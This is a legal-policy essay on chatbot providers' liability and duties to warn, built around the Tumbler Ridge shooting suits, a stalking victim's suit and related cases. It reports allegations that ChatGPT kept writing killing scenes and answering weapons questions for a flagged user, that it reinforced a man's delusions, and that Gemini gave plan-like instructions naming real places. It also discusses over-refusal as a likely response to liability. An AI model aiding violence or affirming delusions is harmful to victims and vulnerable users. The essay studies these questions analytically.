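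Entrustment fits her case better because it doesn't require a threat. OpenAI had closed the account, restored it, and then received a victim's detailed description of what he was doing with it. After that, letting him keep access looks like leaving car keys with a driver known to be dangerous. The argument is strongest for any reports he produced with ChatGPT after she notified OpenAI.

She also has an argument based on undertaking, because OpenAI promised her it would take "appropriate action". If she put off going to court or to the police because she believed OpenAI was dealing with him, its failure to follow up may have left her less safe than a refusal would have. She would need evidence that she relied on the promise.

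Eugene Volokh, a law professor, doubts that most of Doe's claims will succeed. He sees her injuries as emotional distress without physical injury, which negligence law usually compensates only in a narrow range of cases. He thinks a negligent defamation claim, which her complaint did not include, might be viable because ChatGPT allegedly made false and damaging statements about her that the man could foreseeably pass on.

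The physical harm at Tumbler Ridge is beyond question, but nothing made public so far shows that the attacker had named the school or any of its pupils to ChatGPT by June 2025. The reported conversations before the flag concerned violent scenarios, including some at a shopping mall. The families are therefore in much the same position as the parents in *Thompson*, who lost because the threat was to children in general. The families can reply that the police, if called, could have investigated without knowing the target, but the *Thompson* court also rejected a duty to notify the police.

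A claim based on an undertaking would also be difficult, because people in the town didn't know that OpenAI was reviewing her account and so could not have relied on the review. The families would have to argue that the review made the danger worse, for example because closing the account taught her to hide from OpenAI while leaving her free to return.

The entrustment argument depends on the second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports the Gebala suit's allegation that the supposed ban was only a one-off deactivation, which the user could get around by following OpenAI's own published guidance. If this is true, OpenAI did not knowingly restore her access, but it may have told her how to regain it.

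The families' best argument is probably that OpenAI increased the risk. They allege that ChatGPT kept writing scenes of killing and answering her questions about weapons after the flag. What the employees learned in June would then be evidence that the later harm was foreseeable, and the families would not need to show that OpenAI was in a position like a therapist's. They would still have to prove that the replies contributed to the attack.

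### What a provider could do short of calling the police

The public argument about Tumbler Ridge has focused on the provider not calling the RCMP, but a duty of reasonable care could require less than that. What it requires could also change as the evidence becomes stronger.

Ending access is the simplest measure. It limits what the provider contributes and reveals nothing to anyone else. The Gebala suit seeks a court order that would make OpenAI ban users whose accounts it had deactivated for violent misuse, according to Newsday. A ban would do little unless the company also stopped those users from opening new accounts, for instance by checking whether a new account uses the same device or payment card as a banned one. OpenAI says it has improved its detection of repeat violators. Such checks would sometimes lock out a brother or flatmate who shares the banned user's computer, so people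 would need a quick way to appeal.

Warning a named person can be difficult. A provider may have only a first name, or a name that hundreds of people share, and a message to the wrong woman would frighten her and expose the user's private conversations. A warning can also provoke the user if he hears about it. Most of these difficulties do not arise in Doe's case, because she had contacted OpenAI herself. But her lawyers want a court to make the company warn everyone its records identify as a target. That would include many people who have never heard of the account.

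Answering a victim's notice properly is the most modest step and the easiest to justify. OpenAI could have assigned Doe's report to one person, checked the account against the documents she described, and told her within a few days whether it had acted. It could also have preserved the chat logs and explained how the police could request them. None of this requires predicting violence. Doe is asking the court to order, among other things, prompt internal review of credible stalking reports and a rule that staff may not reverse a safety decision without documenting why. That rule might have stopped OpenAI's staff from restoring the account in August.

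The main objection is that people could make false reports. A controlling husband could claim that his wife is stalking him to get her account closed, or to find out whether she has been asking a chatbot for help. A provider would therefore have to check the report against the conversations and tell the person complaining as little as possible about them. That takes trained staff, though far fewer than a system that reviews every violent conversation would need.

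### Whether therapists are the right model

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior supports a narrow version of the Tarasoff duty. It would begin only after an automated system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, and it could initially cover just the most serious and credible threats. She thinks the duty would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, who have to break a strict promise of confidentiality to warn someone. It would also let courts ask what a company knew and did without first having to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

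Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and that moderators are not clinicians. A therapist has dozens of patients, whereas a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence without naming anyone. She expects many false positives.

Lior gives the example of the suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, the Florida man whose father blames Gemini. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that no restriction followed. Lior thinks this could support a duty to protect, but she does not mention any employee reading the flagged conversations. If nobody did, her narrower rule would not apply, because it requires human review, and a company could avoid the duty by not having anyone read what its systems flag.

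Lior recognises that a duty based on knowledge may encourage companies to monitor less, although she expects courts to reject deliberate blindness. She may be too confident, at least in California, because a company with no duty to protect strangers ordinarily has no duty to look for people who threaten them. Counting repeated serious flags as knowledge would reduce the incentive to ignore them, but a company could still switch off the classifier. Preventing that would take a separate duty to monitor, which would demand much more than the plaintiffs do, since their complaint is about a call that OpenAI's staff had already discussed.

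Altman has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the kind of confidentiality that conversations with therapists have. Ryan Calo, a law professor, replied that such protection does not necessarily hold where harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). Altman's suggestion is about what the law should become, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's argument in court that it is not a therapist now. But if legislators did give chatbot conversations this protection, they would have good reason to include the exception for threats that applies to therapists.

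Volokh is sceptical of the Tarasoff rule even for therapists, though he acknowledges in another post on The Volokh Conspiracy that most judges who have considered it disagree with him. He accepts the principle behind entrustment, that people must take reasonable care when they do something that might help another person cause harm, but he questions how far it extends. A modern car helps a reckless driver do damage and may be able to detect erratic driving, and he asks whether the manufacturer must therefore have the car report the driver to the police.

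Few people would say that ordinary negligence law already requires this. The example is a good objection to a general duty to monitor and report users, but it is less effective against Doe. A closer comparison would be a car-hire firm that took a car back from a customer, returned it to him the next day, and then received a letter from a woman he was following in it.

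## The view that providers owe strangers no such duty

Volokh's question about the reckless driver's car expresses the intuition behind the defence. People who decide to shoot or stalk someone are responsible for doing so, and the law rarely shifts that responsibility to the companies whose products they used beforehand. OpenAI has made versions of this argument to two federal courts, in the suits over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University. A less redacted version of its Tumbler Ridge motion became public on 7 December 2026, weeks after the company filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

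A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case before the two sides exchange evidence. When deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so OpenAI has to show that it would owe the families nothing even if ChatGPT wrote everything they say it wrote. The company can therefore complain of selective quotation without denying the quotations. Some of the arguments below come mainly from outside lawyers. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) gives the fullest independent defence. Tone works for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that takes part in such cases.

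### Therapists, strangers and created risks

OpenAI's denial that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn rests on a short argument.

1. People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else unless a special relationship exists.
2. A company that answers questions from hundreds of millions of people has no such relationship with any of them, or with the people around them.
3. OpenAI therefore had no duty to warn anybody about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whatever its employees had read.

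OpenAI has pleaded this in the Tumbler Ridge cases, and Law360 reports that the company also denies any duty to warn in the Florida State suit. The plaintiffs answer that they don't need the comparison with a therapist if ChatGPT itself made the attacker more dangerous.

One ruling in Florida supports finding a duty. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists among her rulings that the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. Florida courts can find a duty where a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, even without a special relationship. The judge in the Florida State suit does not have to follow Conway, but her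 reasoning is an obvious starting point for the plaintiff. It leaves a large gap, however, because Garcia's son was a user of the product and the people shot on the campus were not.

OpenAI's argument is stronger against claims about its silence than against claims about ChatGPT's replies.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the crime

Negligence law makes people pay only for harm of a kind they could reasonably have foreseen. The defence says that before the attack, the user's messages looked much like those of many people who never hurt anyone. If so, a reasonable company would not have expected the crime, and the provider was not careless in failing to prevent it.

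OpenAI has argued this most directly in the Florida State suit, where it says it could not have known what the gunman planned. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it points to its reviewers' judgement at the time, but the complaint alleges that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

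Tone also argues from scale. A publisher that prints a guide to attacking a particular building knows what the guide is for, whereas a developer that releases a model able to write about anything has much less reason to expect that a user will ask it for the same information, and cannot track every user's intentions. Tone concedes that repeated warnings to a developer could strengthen a plaintiff's case on this point, but thinks courts should still hesitate to recognise a duty.

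The Florida State plaintiff replies that OpenAI should have built safeguards to alert someone that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Brown, who thinks the questions looked innocent, objects even to the claim that ChatGPT "advised" the accused student on what makes the media cover a mass shooting, a question a criminologist might well ask.

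When California courts decide whether a duty exists, they ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have predicted the specific attack. OpenAI can hardly say that violence by users in general is unforeseeable, since it has a policy for referring dangerous users to the police.

California courts also require harm to be more foreseeable before they impose a more burdensome precaution. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the state's Supreme Court said a shopping centre would rarely have to hire security guards unless similar crimes had happened there before. Monitoring every student's questions for signs of an attack would be a heavy burden, unlike taking a second look at an account already closed over gun violence. The defence is therefore fairly strong in the Florida State case, since nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI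 had read those chats before the shooting. It is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had debated a referral, and weaker still against Doe, who had told the company who was harassing her.

### The attacker's own choice

A third defence concerns causation. A deliberate crime normally counts as the cause of the harm it does. The attacker chose the target and carried out the attack, and the provider did neither. On this view, whatever the attacker read on a screen in the preceding months is background and not a legal cause of the deaths.

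OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it should not be legally responsible for what its users do, according to IT之家. Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT was "not responsible" for the Florida State shooting, though it was responding to a criminal investigation, not filing a pleading in the civil suit. Its most explicit causation defence comes from a case about suicide. In the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI told the court that the full chat history showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It noted that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A lawyer could make the same point about several of the attackers, who were ill or violent-minded before they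 used a chatbot.

The legal half of this argument is weaker than it sounds, because courts do not usually treat a crime as breaking the chain of causation when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Poddar's choice to kill Tatiana Tarasoff did not end her parents' case against the therapist. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing each other to find him forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although the teenagers had chosen to speed. Unlike the shooters, the teenagers did not intend to kill anyone, but the case shows that a speaker can owe a duty to a stranger whom a listener hurts.

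The factual part of this view is stronger. Soelberg's estate alleges that the murder-suicide "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News. The estate must prove this about a man with a long history of illness, and a judge cannot settle it from the chats alone.

The Tumbler Ridge families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attacker, which is harder to prove than negligence. Tone cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in favor of Twitter, which relatives of terrorism victims had sued. The justices found that the claim rested on "passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to stop others. That case involved a federal terrorism statute, but the court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting. ChatGPT's alleged replies were more active than anything Twitter did, but a model's reply is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to help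 with a murder.

### Free speech and the older media cases

The free-speech argument is potentially the broadest, because it could defeat claims about dangerous replies even where the company was careless.

1. A court that awards damages for words restricts speech, as the US Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).
2. A chatbot's replies are speech, or at least information that users have a right to receive.
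3. The replies in question fall outside the recognised exceptions, such as defamation and incitement to imminent violence.
4. The First Amendment therefore prevents courts from making a provider pay for them under ordinary negligence or product law.

OpenAI appears to have raised a First Amendment defense in Florida, since Law360 reports that the widow's filing there responds to one. Miller (2026) predicted the same obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge families in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, but published accounts of OpenAI's motion in those cases do not mention the First Amendment. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, with the usual exceptions.

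Character.AI made the argument in Garcia's case, and Conway rejected it, "at least for now" in the words of Payne's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). She was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage, but she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers opposed Character.AI, argues that the output is unprotected because no human intended to express it. The group says Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett that questioned protection for algorithmic output without human involvement. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) asked for an immediate appeal. Conway refused to certify one, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

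The point about intention goes too far if it removes all protection from chatbot output. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the government would restrict what people can read, even though no human had written the criticism. But courts can protect users from such a law without excusing every careless reply.

American courts have considered similar claims about older media for decades.

| Case | What the plaintiffs blamed | Victim | Result |
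|---|---|---|---|
| *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981) | An assault scene in a television film | A girl whose attackers had allegedly copied it | Claim failed |
| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | An Ozzy Osbourne song | A listener who killed himself | Claim failed |
| *Watters v. TSR* (1990) | The role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons | A player who killed himself | Claim failed |
| *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) | Errors in a mushroom guide | Two readers who needed liver transplants | Claim failed |
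| *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) | A "gun for hire" advertisement in a magazine | A man murdered by the advertiser's associates | Publisher liable |
| *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) | A manual for contract killers | Three people murdered by a reader | Court let the claim proceed |
| *Sanders v. Acclaim* (2002) | Violent video games and a film | A teacher killed at Columbine High School | Claim failed |

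The publishers generally won when they had put out a work for a general audience and someone misused or misunderstood it. In *Winter*, the court accepted the risk that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". The publishers lost two cases, both over text much more closely tied to a crime. The *Soldier of Fortune* advertisement offered a gunman's services, and the publisher of the manual in *Rice* had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended anything similar, so *Rice* is a weaker precedent for the families than its facts suggest.

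*Winter* also contains a passage that helps the plaintiffs. The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also be a product.

Plaintiffs have tried before to avoid these precedents by blaming a company's technology instead of its content. Tone describes a suit against Netflix over a girl's suicide after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager who kills herself. Her family objected to the algorithm that recommended the series, but the judge answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." OpenAI could use that sentence against a claim about sycophancy. It would be much less useful against a claim that employees should have called the police, because that claim is about the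 company's failure to act on information and would not require the chatbot to reply differently to anyone.

### When the text answers back

A book contains the same words for every reader, whereas ChatGPT responds to what one user has typed and can change its replies when he says something alarming. OpenAI's argument that it could not know its reader is therefore weaker than a publisher's, at least for facts the user put into the conversation. Whether OpenAI "knew" a fact that only its software had processed is still open. Tone argues that no developer can keep track of all that context. This is true of a developer's staff, but less obviously true of the system that writes the next reply.

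Because a chatbot replies to each user individually, the older courts' fear of censorship also carries less weight. In *Watters*, the judges worried that the only practical way to keep the game from a fragile player would be not to sell it at all. OpenAI's model could decline to tell Soelberg that his mother was poisoning him and still write a scene about a poisoned son for a novelist. How often it could distinguish the two requests is a practical question, but OpenAI would not have to refuse such scenes to everyone.

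Dungeons & Dragons is also the closest of the older cases in that players make up the story together and a game master responds to what they do. But TSR supplied the rules and not the game master's responses, whereas one company supplies both for ChatGPT.

Tone accepts that a chatbot differs from a book and compares it instead to a stranger giving advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania coal operator taunted a business visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The court found no duty because it presumed that an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" could decide for himself. That presumption fits some people poorly. Soelberg was apparently delusional, Raine was a teenager, and Suzanne Adams, who died, had made no decision about ChatGPT.

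Tone acknowledges another limit to the comparison with a stranger. Someone who explains in general terms how crimes happen differs from someone who knows of a plan to rob a particular bank and coaches the robber through it. Plaintiffs say some chatbots have done the second. The suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death alleges that Gemini's instructions referred to real companies and places. If that is accurate, the comparison with a general reference book fails for those messages, though Google can still argue that no person there knew about them.

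Jane Bambauer, a law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, warns that the choice of comparison could produce bad rules, since existing rules on duty could be too broad for AI, too narrow, or both at once. A court might excuse a provider whose model coached someone through a crime if it treats every chat as a book, or hold a provider liable for a recipe if it treats every chat as professional advice.

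### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, shields online companies from liability over comments, advertisements, pictures and videos on their platforms, as Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) explains. It might protect OpenAI because it bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A language model learned its patterns from text that other people wrote, and it writes only in response to a user's prompt. If that makes its replies other people's information, OpenAI is not liable for them.

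Commentators make the Section 230 argument more than OpenAI does. Published accounts of OpenAI's motions in the two shooting cases do not mention Section 230, and Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

This argument is also the weakest of the five. The statute does not protect a company from liability for information it helped to create or develop, even in part. The Tumbler Ridge complaint, as Global News describes it, alleges that ChatGPT wrote the violent stories. The attacker may have supplied the idea for each story, but the model produced the sentences. The statute might protect a provider whose chatbot merely reproduced a web page or passed on a user's threat unchanged.

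Recent cases against social media companies make the Section 230 defence look even less promising. In November 2025 a California judge again rejected it in suits over harm to young users' mental health and sent three cases to trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025). In February 2026 another California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims about TikTok's allegedly addictive features. These companies mainly host what other people post, which is the situation Congress had in mind. If the defence can fail when claims concern their own design choices, it will probably be harder to use for a company whose model writes the text.

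### What broad liability could do to other users

Even if the legal arguments were evenly balanced, a California court would have to weigh the consequences to the community before imposing a duty, and Tone argues that these would be severe. Nearly 100 liability suits are already pending, by one tracker's count. Providers cannot review each reply before it goes out, so if they faced broad liability, they would restrict whole subjects.

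Suppose, for example, that a provider earns two cents from each violent story its model writes, and one story in ten million leads to a lawsuit that costs $10 million. The expected cost is a dollar a story, fifty times the revenue, so the provider would do better to refuse all ten million requests. Its accounts would not include the pleasure or insight that readers got from the other stories.

Providers would probably restrict fiction first, but other uses would suffer too. A woman who asks whether her ex-husband's messages are a threat has to repeat those messages, and a nervous provider's model might give her only a hotline number. A man who types that he wants to hit his boss may calm down if the chatbot talks to him, but a refusal could leave him angrier and alone. Researchers, teachers and reporters who study massacres need to ask about motives, publicity and failed warnings, which an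 attacker might also ask about.

Those users have no lawyer in a suit between a victim and a company. A version of the problem arose in Doe's case in April 2026, when a court ordered OpenAI to cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT for three weeks. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh asked whether a court could also cut off someone's Gmail account, and whether it mattered that the man was not a party and could not defend his own speech rights. The order seems reasonable for a man facing charges over violent threats, but it would be more troubling if courts routinely issued such orders on one side's account of a breakup.

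The policy argument is persuasive against strict liability for anything a user does after a dark conversation, because even a careful provider would have to pay. It is weaker against negligence, where reasonable precautions are a defence. Even then, a provider unsure what a jury will consider reasonable may still refuse too much. Tone relies on judges' predictions about books and games and does not measure how lawsuits have changed chatbots' replies.

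Some duties would barely affect ordinary conversations. OpenAI could investigate a stalking victim's complaint, or keep a banned user from returning, without refusing other users' requests for fiction. But a duty to search all conversations for danger would require the company to examine what every user writes, including users who never notice a refusal.

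## The view that monitoring and reporting users does its own harm

Privacy lawyers and civil-liberties groups worry mainly about harm to users who will never hurt anyone. Rules that would require companies to read private conversations and pass some to the police concern them more than lawsuits over a chatbot's replies.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist contrasts rules on what a chatbot tells people with rules that make its provider monitor what people tell it. He thinks a monitoring rule would be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents. He concedes that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have done more good than closing her account, but he would judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it followed them.

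Other critics doubt that providers can assess threats. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that professional threat assessors consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, while a provider has only fragments of text. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police knew about the young woman's mental health crises and the guns in her home, but OpenAI did not. The case also supports reporting, however, because OpenAI had recent conversations that the police had never seen, and a referral would have let the police consider them alongside what they already knew.

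Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has been more guarded. His office investigated OpenAI jointly with three provincial regulators, and he called the duty to tell the authorities about risks "a separate issue", according to paNOW. In *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026), Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, says that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find another reason to want it.

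Psychiatrists raised a similar objection in the 1970s, when the American Psychiatric Association told the court in *Tarasoff* that therapists could not reliably predict violence. Justice William Clark warned in dissent that patients would avoid treatment or hold back in it, leaving the public less safe. Some people also tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, although a chatbot isn't a therapist.

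### Whether people would stop confiding

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, says that without privacy protections people would be "chilled" from using chatbots to learn and seek help, for example by asking how to escape an abusive relationship. EFF was writing about police demands for chat records, but Diab makes the same prediction about a duty to report.

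People's current behaviour gives this prediction little support. In a Leger poll that Osman cites, 83% of Canadians were worried about AI and their privacy. Yet almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that women shared sensitive details about their sexual and reproductive health, although some American states have made abortion a crime.

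Both papers describe people who had already chosen to use a chatbot, so they can't show how many others stayed away. Many users may also not know that providers scan for violence. A widely reported law requiring companies to call the police could change users' behaviour, and comparing what people wrote before and after it took effect would be a better test.

### Police visits and mistaken reports

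In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company notified the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how messages to a chatbot can become evidence for a prosecution. The case is solid evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made a mistake, because the published facts don't show whether she meant the threat.

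OpenAI has said it worries about reporting people who turn out to be harmless, because a police interrogation can be distressing, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article that The Star republished. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that false positives include people writing fiction and researchers who invent threats to test a chatbot. He still thinks a conversation is easier to judge than a search query, because it contains much more text, and he wants the police to decide which threats are credible.

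For users who are ill, the fear is that a report will bring police when they need medical care. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Marks, which warned that automated detection of suicide risk on social media could lead to confrontations with police or needless hospitalisation. That warning concerns a similar system and does not measure the effects of chatbot referrals.

The prediction that companies would report too much has better support. American platforms must already report child sexual abuse material when they find it. A 2024 study of that system, also cited by Cheon and colleagues, documented poor reports and overloaded investigators. Reports of violent intent would probably be worse, because a company can compare an image with known illegal files, but someone has to interpret a threat. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil-liberties advocate, told The New York Times that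 the police can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable.

Critics also fear that companies would report some groups more than others. A classifier might mistake slang or song lyrics for threats, or flag people with intrusive violent thoughts because they write about violence so often. Reviewers might read the same sentence differently depending on the user's name. This remains a prediction for chatbot referrals, and outsiders can't easily test it. Cheon and colleagues cite Christakis's observation that companies disclose little about how many users they refer, what criteria they use, or how often they are wrong.

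### Chats put to other uses

The evidence of stored conversations being used for unrelated purposes is much firmer. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations and others suing it over copyright, according to National Law Review. The users had nothing to do with that dispute. Judge Stein rejected a comparison with wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to another National Law Review article.

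*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses what a Forbes reporter called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. Few people would object to that search, but the worry is about broader warrants that would make a company list every user who had typed a particular prompt.

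Google's experience with location data makes that worry reasonable. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) recounts how police began asking Google to identify everyone who had been near a given place. Such requests grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. So far, governments have made very few demands for OpenAI's data relative to its number of users.

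None of these demands depended on a duty to report, and courts could order the same disclosures without one. A reporting duty would worsen the problem mainly if it led companies to keep more conversations for longer, so they could later defend a decision not to call the police.

### What the Stored Communications Act permits

The main American statute on this subject is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications for the public from disclosing their contents, and police normally need a warrant to obtain them.

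In an emergency, the Act allows but does not require a provider to give communications to a government authority. The provider must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that disclosure can't wait. OpenAI's policy from January 2026 uses similar wording, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Other exceptions apply when the user consents or when a provider inadvertently comes across material that appears to concern a crime. A provider that ran a classifier to look for such material would have trouble arguing that it found the material inadvertently.

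If the Act covers chatbots, it limits what a court or a state legislature could require of providers. A rule that they must report worrying but non-urgent conversations might require disclosures that federal law forbids. The emergency exception also allows disclosure only to the government, so a provider could not use it to send a threatened woman extracts from her former partner's chats.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Pfefferkorn argues that it does, because for more than twenty years courts have treated what people send to a website as electronic communications, even though a machine receives it. She also notes that the agent who sought the OpenAI warrant cited the Act, though she admits he may have copied the wording from a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that panellists at a 2026 privacy conference agreed with her conclusion but acknowledged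 that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. If the Act does not apply, a provider has much more freedom to report users, and users have to rely on its privacy policy, state law and the Constitution for protection.

Mandatory searches could also raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times that if the law made companies do police work, courts might treat them as government agents and their investigations as unreasonable searches. A dangerous user's lawyer could then try to have the chats excluded at trial. This objection is stronger against compulsory scanning than against a duty to report what a company has found on its own. The law on child abuse material already makes that distinction, requiring companies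 to report material they know about but not to search for it.

### The order to unseal the Tumbler Ridge chats

The question of whether the Act applies came up when OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations secret. American court records are normally open, so the company had to give Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley specific, compelling reasons to seal them. On 3 December 2026 she ruled that it had not done so. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes how she dealt with each of OpenAI's three arguments.

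- The police investigation: OpenAI pointed to the RCMP's continuing inquiry, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it.
- British Columbia's privacy law: Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that in more than a month no person or body from the province had asserted a privacy interest.
- The Stored Communications Act: OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

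Corley added that sealing everything was particularly inappropriate when the press had already published many of the messages. Conversations containing practical advice on weapons and explosives remain sealed for now, at the plaintiffs' request, and she gave the parties 14 days to work out a narrow proposal for them. Some names also stay hidden for safety reasons, according to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026). The plaintiffs had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems is central to the case.

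Lee, a British Columbia lawyer, takes the order as a sign that a company's privacy arguments give users little protection. That is true as a practical warning, but the order is narrower than it may seem. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to prove its point about the Act, so another provider could still argue it better. The user was also dead, and OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting secrecy. It would be a much harder case if a living user objected to the publication of her chats.

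### Canadian and European rules

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Police usually need a judge's production order to compel disclosure. Lee thinks there is a strong argument that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects chatbot conversations, but she knows of no Canadian appeal court that has directly ruled on this.

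The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also lets a company share personal data without consent to protect someone's life. Its preamble treats reporting individual cases of possible crimes or threats to public security as a legitimate interest. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must tell the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but governments may not impose a general duty to monitor. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's provider counts as a hosting service.

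### The reply that providers already scan conversations

Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and technology at McGill University, accepts that the privacy concerns are legitimate but told Osman that companies already monitor people's conversations without any regulation. After the Las Vegas explosion in January 2025, for example, OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where an automated system alerts staff to users who seem increasingly dangerous. This monitoring flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Owen argues that the public doesn't know who uses the results, or on what terms.

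This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that chats are private until a legislature acts. It is a weaker answer to Diab, who worries about how a duty would change companies' incentives. A provider that faces penalties for missing an attacker, but none for sending police to a novelist's house, will flag more conversations and refer more of them. Mistakes also do more harm at each step. If a classifier wrongly flags a story, the writer may never know. If a reviewer then reads it, the writer has lost some privacy, and if the company refers it to the police, the writer may have to explain it to an armed officer.

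Cheon and colleagues base their analysis on such steps and argue that each new recipient or purpose needs its own justification. They examined 27 public documents from six large American companies, and none disclosed which specific facts would lead to a referral or whether the user would be told afterwards. Some documents combined a broad right to share data with a narrower safety notice, and no company made clear which took precedence. Owen's reply therefore strengthens the case for disclosure rules more than the case for additional reports.

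### What these critics would do instead

Geist wants companies to publish their standards for referring users and how many they refer each year. This would not harm users and would let outsiders start to check for overreporting. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, is a step in this direction. It would require chatbot companies to give a regulator any criteria they have for alerting the RCMP. But Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, predicts in an Epoch Times article that the bill's vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to refer doubtful cases.

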